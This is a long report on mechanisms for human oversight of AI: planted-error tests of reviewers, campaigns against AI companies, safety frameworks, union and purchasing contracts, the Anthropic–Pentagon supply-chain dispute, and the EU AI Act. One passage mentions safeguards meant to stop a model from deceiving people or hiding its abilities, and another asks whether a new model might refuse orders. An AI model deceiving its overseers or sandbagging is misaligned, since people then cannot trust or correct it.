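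**Time per case.** Software can record how long a reviewer has a file open. A very short time is good evidence that nobody reviewed the case. At the Los Angeles court, four minutes for 55 pages should have been a warning, since the trained research assistants who audited the cases took 14 minutes on average. A long time is only weak evidence of review, because a reviewer can open a file and leave the desk, and a company can lock the "approve" button for three minutes without making anyone read. Even accurate times are a poor measure of review quality. In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues accounted for other differences.

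**Override rates.** If reviewers never reverse a decision, either the system is excellent or they are approving everything. Green doubts that the override rate is a good test of oversight, and the insurer's figures show why. Perfect reviewers would reverse the 200 wrongly decided claims out of 10,000, or 2%. Reviewers who reversed 200 claims at random would have the same rate, but on average they would correct only four wrong decisions and spoil 196 right ones. A company that has to report a minimum rate can tell its staff to reverse a few small claims every day. The rate is more useful if independent experts check samples of both the reversals and the approvals.

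The most direct test of reviewers is to plant known errors among the decisions they review, count how many they catch, and remove the rest before they affect anyone. The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%, but if they catch 7 out of 10, it could be from about 40% to 89%. Testers also have to count how many correct decisions reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

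A company that writes its own test can make it easy. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of swapped digits and 31% of rule violations, so a company that planted only swapped digits could have reported that its reviewers catch 82% of errors. Companies could also warn staff when a test is coming, or plant errors that look different from real ones. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted defects can overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones. The inspector should therefore choose the errors and the day of the test, and could draw the errors from real denials that patients later overturned on appeal.

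## Campaigns and binding agreements aimed at AI companies

An insurer is unlikely to let an outsider plant errors among its claims unless someone gives it a reason. In 2023, Jamie Harris, who has studied the history of several social movements, proposed that AI safety groups copy the campaigns that won cage-free pledges.

Harris saw a gap between experts writing policy proposals and small protest groups calling for a halt to AI development. Hardly anyone ran campaigns in which paid staff pressed a particular company for months. Other movements had done this with some success. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, and pressure campaigns probably led Starbucks to adopt fair trade certification sooner.

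### Johnston's two objections

Tyler Johnston left The Humane League to run campaigns aimed at AI companies, but he doubted that they would give in as food companies had. In his account, a company decides by comparing what it would lose by holding out with what it would lose by complying. A developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to a competitor and never win them back, so its losses from complying may have no limit.

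He also thought campaigners had nothing precise to ask of AI developers, whereas a farm either has cages or it doesn't. A developer could promise "external audits", but nobody had settled who the auditors should be or what they should test.

In response to the first objection, Harris argued that a close race also makes developers easier to hurt. Suppose each month of delay costs a developer $200 million. If safety tests cause a two-month delay, complying costs $400 million, and a campaign that threatens $50 million in damage from bad publicity will fail. But if the campaign drives away enough engineers to delay the next model by three months, holding out costs $600 million. Johnston accepted the point and became less sure of his objection, although it is unclear whether any campaign could cause a delay that long.

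Johnston himself suggested an answer to the second objection. When animal groups wanted companies to switch to slower-growing chickens, no one yet knew which breeds were best, so companies promised to use whatever breeds a named certifier approved once the research was done. A developer could likewise promise to run the tests that a trusted certifier approves and to publish the results. But no such certifier seems to exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no standardized external audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies.

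### Pressure on business customers

Both objections are weaker when a campaign targets companies that use AI rather than companies that develop it. The insurer in the earlier example would need about six people to review every denied claim, which would cost $1,500 a day, or roughly $550,000 a year. That cost is limited, and paying it won't make the insurer fall behind in a technology race. The demand can also be precise: the insurer would let an outside inspector plant the errors and would publish how many the reviewers catch.

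Business customers can also pressure developers. Johnston says animal groups did best with catering companies, which feared losing a hospital or university contract worth millions. Something similar has begun with AI. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organizers of a ChatGPT boycott describe one person at the University of Edinburgh who gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year.

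The threat to switch developers is credible because businesses already do so. Alberto reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% in 2023 to 40%. Those customers probably moved for better products rather than ethical reasons, but a developer that has lost nearly half its share has reason to listen to its remaining customers.

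### The Midas Project

Johnston founded The Midas Project in 2024 to run corporate campaigns on AI. The group first targeted Cognition, a startup that makes the autonomous coding agent Devin, and demanded that it test Devin for dangerous capabilities. Critics objected that Cognition mostly builds on other companies' models, so the developers of those models matter more. Johnston answered that a small group should start with a company too small to ignore it, as animal groups had started with local restaurants before taking on McDonald's.

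Cognition responded by publishing an acceptable use policy, a much smaller step than testing the product, since such a policy only tells customers what they may not do with it. The Midas Project acknowledged in a funding appeal, a few months after it began, that it had no strong record of changing how AI companies evaluate risks. It had started with less than $25,000 and one full-time employee, and Johnston suspected that companies would not take such campaigns seriously until the campaigns reached a certain size. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a campaign as large as the one against Costco could do.

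The group has since put more of its effort into checking whether companies keep their promises, and now describes itself as a watchdog. It takes no money from the companies it monitors. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's policy called for on models with a high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had put in that category. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that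 this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The ChatGPT boycott

The QuitGPT boycott began in early 2026 over politics. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group that supports President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work and its competitor Anthropic did not.

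US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. But few people uninstall a popular app on a normal day, so even a rise this large may not reduce the number of users much. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only 2% lower than a week earlier, and the worldwide number rose by 3% on 2 March.

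The organizers' figures are hard to interpret. They say 4.5 million people have joined, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that an earlier count of 2.5 million included anyone who had shared news of the boycott on social media. The organizers estimate that the campaign led people to cancel a little over 200,000 paid subscriptions. Alberto puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at about 50 million, so the cancellations would amount to 0.4% of them. At $20 a month each, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year, or 0.16% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

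Later data don't show how large the boycott's effect was. YipitData followed 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, and found that 80.4% were still subscribers six months later. Without a similar figure for an earlier period, nobody can tell how many of the others would have left anyway. ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps had also fallen before the boycott, from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026.

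On 2 March, two days after announcing its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI said the two sides had added a clause against using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, although they had not yet formally signed the new wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the change to a widespread backlash. The timing makes it likely that public anger contributed, but journalists and civil liberties advocates were also criticizing the deal, so the change can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

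The boycotters have no way to enforce the clause. If the Pentagon breaks it, OpenAI can end the contract, according to the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract mostly repeats existing rules on human control of weapons. The AI may not direct autonomous weapons by itself where law or Pentagon policy requires a person to be in control. OpenAI also says that it runs the models on its own cloud system and that this rules out fully autonomous weapons.

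The organizers had also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political groups. They said they would continue until OpenAI met all their demands, and *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) found them still campaigning in June.

QuitGPT asked for very little compared with cage-free campaigns, because switching to another chatbot is free and takes minutes. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) asks people to give up the technology altogether, which is much harder. Neither boycott does much for oversight inside companies. A patient, for example, can delete ChatGPT but doesn't choose the software her insurer uses to process claims.

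### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety policies, often called frameworks, for their most capable models. Twenty companies eventually signed. Each agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and, if it couldn't, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

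The frameworks were due in February 2025. By the end of that year, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models. Six had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish full frameworks.

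The published frameworks commit companies to less than the Seoul text suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would still score only 54%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct. But in most frameworks, companies write only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, so outsiders can't tell whether they have broken their word.

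A company can also rewrite its own AI framework, whereas Kroger could miss its cage-free deadline but couldn't change the definition of a cage. METR's *Published company policies* records that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. Frequent updates may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

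Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and modify their models. It argued that those customers can add their own safety controls, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

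Companies had also been uneven in keeping earlier commitments, which they made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on those commitments. The average was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so a company that kept a promise privately would get no credit.

A company that breaks the Seoul commitments faces no penalty apart from bad publicity. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. At $30 billion a year, OpenAI would earn that back in about 18 minutes. The law may also discourage precise promises, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause can never violate that statement. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

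### Two announcements in November 2026

On 30 November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web. The proposal comes closer to the precise demand that Johnston was looking for. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days that developers could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

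No company has yet committed to this proposal. A binding agreement would have to specify who takes the measurements and what happens to a developer that exceeds the limit. Without those terms, if one developer exceeded it, the others could do little except complain or exceed it too.

Anthropic made a more concrete promise on the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic started early, it would risk its reputation and perhaps some of its staff, but no outside party has a contract under which to object. Outsiders might not find out, because training happens inside data centers they can't enter.

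The delay is still some evidence against the idea that slowing down brings unlimited losses, because a leading developer decided it could wait six weeks. But the benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

### Union contracts on AI and automation

Workers have won enforceable promises. The Writers Guild of America struck for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation.

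| | Hollywood writers | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Writers Guild of America | International Longshoremen's Association |
| Employers | Film and television studios | United States Maritime Alliance |
| Main terms | AI can't count as a writer. Studios can't make writers use AI, and must tell them when material they receive came from AI. | No fully automated terminals or equipment. Employers must agree on staffing before they bring in partly automated machines. |
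| Enforcement | Union grievance, then arbitration | Union grievance, then arbitration |
| Term | 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026 | Until 30 September 2030 |

The writers' contract mostly works by taking away the savings from AI. A studio can still generate a script with a chatbot, but if it hands that script to a writer to fix, it has to pay and credit her as though the chatbot's draft didn't exist, rather than at the lower rate for a rewrite. For most television series, the contract also sets a minimum number of writers, which rises with the number of episodes.

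The dockworkers' contract keeps people at the controls more directly. The union could insist on this because when its members stop work, ships can't unload at any major port from Maine to Texas, and importers can't quickly reroute that much cargo.

Both contracts protect jobs, but neither requires anyone to check whether the workers catch a machine's mistakes. A port could employ a crane operator who watches a screen all day and never intervenes. Turning such a contract into a rule on oversight would require adding clauses on the reviewer's time, authority and test results to those on staffing.

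Data workers and content moderators, who label training data and remove harmful posts, have won less. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who had developed mental health problems from their work, and to provide better counseling. A court could enforce that settlement, but it didn't guarantee that humans would keep making moderation decisions. In 2023, moderators and data workers in Nairobi, some of whom had worked on ChatGPT, voted to form a union, but the vote didn't yet give them a contract.

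Many data workers, like Bangladeshi garment workers, are employed by a contractor whose customer sets the deadlines and prices. If a union wins better terms from the contractor, the customer may move the work to a cheaper contractor. The Bangladesh Accord dealt with this by having the clothing brands sign, and an agreement for data workers would similarly need AI developers to sign.

### What an AI accord would need

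Buyers of AI may be easier to sign up to binding agreements than developers, for the same reasons that they are easier targets for campaigns. Suppose twenty health insurers use the same claims software, and its maker earns $500,000 a year in profit from each. Adding a reliable stop control and a log of every review would cost the maker $3 million. If only one insurer threatened to leave, the maker would need six years of profit from that insurer to cover the expense, but if all twenty did, it would risk losing $10 million a year. The insurers would need legal advice first, because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors.

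The agreement also needs an outside party with the right to sue or go to arbitration. In Bangladesh, that party was the unions, whose members would die if a building collapsed. Patients have the most to lose from a wrong denial, but they rarely belong to an organization that could negotiate for them. A patients' group with enough money for lawyers might fill this role. A union of the insurers' claims staff would have more experience, but it might prefer rules that require insurers to employ 63 people to approve every claim, even where six people and a good sampling system would serve patients almost as well.

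Inspectors would need the right to arrive unannounced, choose which errors to plant and publish each insurer's results. They would depend on the company's records, so the contract should specify what the software must log and how long the company must keep those records. Medical privacy complicates inspections because the inspectors would be reading real claims.

A penalty for leaving may be the hardest clause to win, and brands faced none when the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal. Under a three-year AI accord, an insurer that quit on the first day and stopped reviewing denials would save about $1.65 million over the term. If each insurer paid a $2 million deposit when it signed and lost it by leaving early, an insurer that quit would lose more than it saved. The deposit would not discourage insurers from leaving once the three years were up, so the outside party would have to start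 negotiating the next agreement well before then.

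## Purchasing rules, from university clothing to government AI contracts

A large buyer can require human oversight by writing it into its own contracts, without first negotiating an accord. A supplier can legally refuse, but it loses the sale.

### When a purchasing rule reaches other customers

Suppose the city parks department from the glove example insists on the safer tanning process, which adds $0.60 to the cost of each pair. Its supplier sells a million pairs a year in total and earns $2 on each pair. The supplier can refuse and lose the city's business, run a second production line for the city's gloves, or switch every glove to the safer process. In the table, no customer will pay more, and a second line costs $100,000 a year in the first two columns and $500,000 in the third.

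| Yearly cost to the supplier | City alone (20,000 pairs) | Group of buyers (350,000 pairs) | Same group, expensive second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and lose the sales | $40,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Run a second line for these buyers | $112,000 | $310,000 | $710,000 |
| Switch every glove | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| **Cheapest choice** | **Refuse** | **Second line** | **Switch every glove** |

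The city buys too few gloves to change how they are made, unless it pays about $3.60 more a pair to make a second production line worthwhile. A group of cities that buys 35% of the gloves can get gloves that meet its rule, but other customers' gloves will change only if running two lines costs more than switching all production.

### University codes for licensed clothing

American universities license their names and logos to companies that make sweatshirts and caps. In the late 1990s students occupied administrative offices to demand that these companies meet labor standards, and many universities wrote codes of conduct into their licenses. A company that broke the code could lose the right to use the logo.

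In 2000, students, universities and labor experts founded the Worker Rights Consortium to investigate the factories. It takes no money from clothing brands, so it has less reason than the brands' auditors to go easy on a factory. It interviews workers away from the factory and publishes its findings.

The consortium's best-known case began when Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras in January 2009, after the workers had formed a union. The company blamed falling demand, but the consortium concluded that hostility to the union was part of the reason. About 100 universities ended or suspended their licensing agreements with Russell. In November, Russell agreed to open a new factory in Honduras, rehire the 1,200 workers and let them organize. The following year the University of Wisconsin dropped Nike because two Honduran suppliers had closed without paying workers the severance they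 were owed. Within months Nike agreed to provide about $1.5 million for the workers.

College clothing is a small part of the US clothing market, so lost license sales alone may not explain why Russell gave in. Students were also running a corporate campaign against the company, and it got bad publicity when a hundred universities canceled contracts. But the cases are good evidence that purchasing rules and corporate campaigns can work in combination, since Russell probably would not otherwise have reopened a factory it had just closed.

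There is much less evidence on factories that never made the news. Nobody seems to have compared wages or safety at factories that sew college clothing with those at similar factories that don't. The closest study is *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), which covers campaigns against clothing and shoe factories in Indonesia in the 1990s. Wages rose considerably at the targeted factories, with no significant loss of jobs overall, though smaller factories became more likely to close. These findings are about corporate campaigns and may not apply to license conditions.

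### State contracts, conflict minerals and forced labor

California and Maryland tied their purchasing to the federal conflict minerals rule. California's 2011 law bars the state from buying related goods or services from a company only if the SEC has won a judgment or settlement against it for violating the rule and the company hasn't fixed the violation. Maryland's 2012 law bars state agencies from knowingly buying from a company that failed to file a required report or filed a false one.

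California's condition is weak because it depends on federal enforcement. The SEC doesn't appear to have brought an enforcement case of this kind, and its staff relaxed enforcement in 2017. A state that wants its contracts to influence suppliers therefore needs its own way to find violations. Maryland's law doesn't require a federal case, but a procurement officer would still have to notice a missing or false report. No one seems to have measured whether either law changed where companies buy their metals.

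US federal contracts also contain conditions on forced labor. Contractors may not confiscate workers' passports or charge them recruitment fees, and since 2015 those with large contracts for work abroad have needed a plan to prevent trafficking. The government can withhold payment or end the contract if a contractor breaks these rules. But GAO found in 2021 that some Army and Navy contracting officials didn't know they were supposed to monitor contractors' efforts to prevent trafficking. As with the state laws, there is no good estimate of how much forced labor the rules have prevented.

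### What government contracts require for AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* sets conditions for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use, train the people who operate the system, and have a fail-safe where feasible. People affected by a decision should also be able to appeal it to a human. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

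The second memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires an agency that buys a high-impact system to get contract terms from the supplier that allow it to meet those conditions. Such terms can make the supplier build in the controls that reviewers need.

Neither memorandum sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. An agency could comply and still give its reviewers four minutes for 55 pages, as the Los Angeles court did, so Green's complaint about false security applies here too. The memoranda also exempt national security systems.

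OMB added a third memorandum in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Under it, contracts for large language models must require truthful and ideologically neutral output. These requirements cover a model's output but do little to determine who checks it.

States and cities have mostly started with disclosure. Under guidelines from 2024, companies that bid for California state contracts must disclose any generative AI in what they sell, and agencies must assess the risks before they buy. A coalition of local governments led by San José publishes a standard fact sheet for AI suppliers and a model contract. One city has little influence over a software company, but hundreds of cities making the same demands are in a position closer to that of the glove buyers in the second and third columns of the table.

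In Europe, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has written model clauses that public buyers can choose to use. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act. It requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and it gives the buyer a right to audit. A city that signs such a contract now can hold its supplier to these terms before the Act's own duties take effect.

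Large private buyers rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to know how many require human oversight. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether any of these government terms have made reviewers better at catching AI's mistakes.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Purchasing rules can also remove limits on AI. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions from its contract terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute.

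US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was in effect a human oversight rule that the seller imposed on the buyer. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically and couldn't see how the department used the model.

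That fall the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

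At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

### The government's measures

A supplier that refuses a purchasing rule usually just loses the customer, but the government went further with Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defense.

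In early March the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect government technology from sabotage and similar threats. Its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's products in the fall.

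The effects spread beyond the government. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in defense.

In court, the government described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers said defense contractors could still use Claude for other work. Under one of the two designations, contractors could even use Claude, with a general license, to write software for a national security system.

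### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the newer law to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which Congress enacted after concerns about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
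| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Main reason for the government's actions | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside and found the measures unconstitutional | Two of three judges upheld the designation |

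Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and gave it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that officials kept negotiating after declaring the company a threat. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. But Lin didn't order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, since the department is free to choose its supplier.

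The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but considered them irrelevant under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the court disagreed with her about motive and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

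The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling against the wider measures remained in effect after the appeals decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

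### Who should decide the limits

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses a weapon or a tool. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that a company is free to criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

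Michael gave two examples of that uncertainty. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to the company's limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny reports that media accounts in the court record identify this operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

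Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence doesn't support this for a model the military already has. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the department tests each new one before approving it. But the D.C. Circuit reasonably answered that the department will need newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Testing reduces that risk but might not reveal every case in which a new model would refuse an order.

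Anthropic's side replies that if the Pentagon couldn't rely on a supplier that keeps two restrictions, it could have solved the problem by ending the contract and buying from someone else. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed that this was enough, because contractors might still build Claude into the systems they sell to the Pentagon, and checking every such use would be slow and expensive.

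Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covers deception and sabotage, not a company's open enforcement of its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

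That warning matters for human oversight because few suppliers will insist on a contract restriction if refusing to remove it can lead to a national security designation. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its own directive. A restriction in a supplier's contract is harder to remove because the supplier has to agree. It is also fair to ask why a private company, which the public can't vote out, should set such a limit. Congress could set it by law, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited.

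### Chinese models in federal contract work

Purchasing rules can also exclude products by country of origin. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that American companies adopt these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

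The effect would depend on how Congress or the agencies wrote the rule. If it applied only to products the government buys, a software company could use an American model for federal customers and a Chinese one for everyone else. If contractors couldn't use Chinese models anywhere in their business, many would probably drop them altogether, much as the glove maker switches every glove when a second line costs too much. Neither version would change whether a person checks the model's decisions.

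### How much bargaining power governments have

The Pentagon's direct spending gave it little power over Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), so the contract could have supplied at most 0.15% of it. A year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the share could have been 1.8%. It fell because sales to other customers grew about twelvefold.

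OpenAI's position is similar. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of that in 2026, the contract would have made up about 0.7% of the $30 billion OpenAI hoped to earn that year.

These figures leave out other agencies and, more importantly, private companies that work for the government. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Suppose the loss were $3 billion. The growth rates in Anthropic's filing imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so the total for 2026 should be at least $50 billion if sales hold up. The loss would then be about 6% of revenue, or 30 times what the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, but the comparison shows why Hegseth's threat to contractors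 was much more powerful than canceling the contract. The threat also had the weakest legal basis of the measures, since Lin found that no law authorized Hegseth to cut off contractors' unrelated business.

A government that wants more human oversight can't count on its own purchases to make a leading developer accept an expensive condition, such as delaying a model for months. It has a better chance of getting features that are cheap to build. A developer could easily justify spending $3 million on the review log and stop control from the insurers' example to win a contract that earns $20 million a year in profit. It may then include them for every customer, because maintaining two versions would cost more.

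Conditions that exist only in a contract are less likely to spread, because a developer can easily write different terms for each customer. Anthropic already gave the Pentagon a separate version of Claude and a looser usage policy than its commercial customers had. A federal clause requiring a human reviewer wouldn't by itself change how a private insurer uses the same model.

Governments have much more influence over some companies that turn models into products. Palantir, a data company that has supplied Claude to the Pentagon, got about 55% of its 2024 revenue from governments, according to its annual report. A smaller company that makes software for deciding welfare claims may sell only to governments. If state agencies bought such software only when an outside inspector could plant errors and publish how many the human reviewers caught, the company would have to make those tests possible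 or leave the business.

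## Laws that require human oversight of AI

A law can reach companies that purchasing rules don't, such as a supermarket chain that sells nothing to the government and uses AI to choose its cashiers. The broadest such law, the European Union's AI Act, gives duties to every firm behind such a hiring tool, but most of those duties don't apply until December 2027.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

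Suppose a software company builds a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, using another developer's large language model. A German supermarket chain buys the tool and interviews the applicants with the highest scores. The Act classes AI used to choose among job applicants as high-risk. The chain is a deployer. The software company is the tool's developer, and Freshfields would call it a "downstream provider" because it builds on someone else's model.

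Article 14 requires the software company to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. This could mean showing a recruiter what lowered an applicant's score and letting her overrule it. According to the European Commission's text, the company can build such measures into the tool or tell the chain to carry them out. The measures must suit the tool's risks and autonomy. The article specifies how many reviewers are needed only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

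Article 26 requires the chain to assign and support human overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that the chain must also follow the tool's instructions and tell applicants that it uses AI in decisions about them. If the chain uses the tool on its own staff, say for promotions, it must first inform them and their representatives. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that the chain must monitor the tool and suspend its use if it becomes a risk.

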